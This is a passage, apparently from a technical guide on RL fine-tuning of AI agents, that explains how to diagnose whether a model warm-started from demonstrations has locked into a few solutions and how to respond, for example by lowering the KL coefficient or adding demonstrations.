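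| The warm start leads on pass@1 but trails on pass@16 and variety, and fails when its usual route is blocked | Lock-in to a few solutions |
| The untrained model never improves, and the warm start beats the format-only model everywhere | The agent needed the demonstrations for more than format |

Training reward alone would not reveal either kind of lock-in. On τ²-bench, starting RL from an expert's episodes raised training reward but not held-out success. If the warm-started agent's training reward also stalls early, lost plasticity is a more likely explanation than a fixed habit.

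If the results point to lock-in, the trainer can check whether the warm-start model could already find the better route before RL, by running it 1,000 times on a task where such a route is known to exist. If the route appears in 1% of attempts, RL had a chance to reinforce it, and the likely causes of lock-in are a KL penalty in the original training or a reward that barely distinguishes the better route from the agent's usual one. Lowering the penalty's coefficient, β, or rewarding shorter solutions may be enough. If the route never appears, its probability is almost certainly below 0.3%, and a few demonstrations of it will probably help more than another long RL run.
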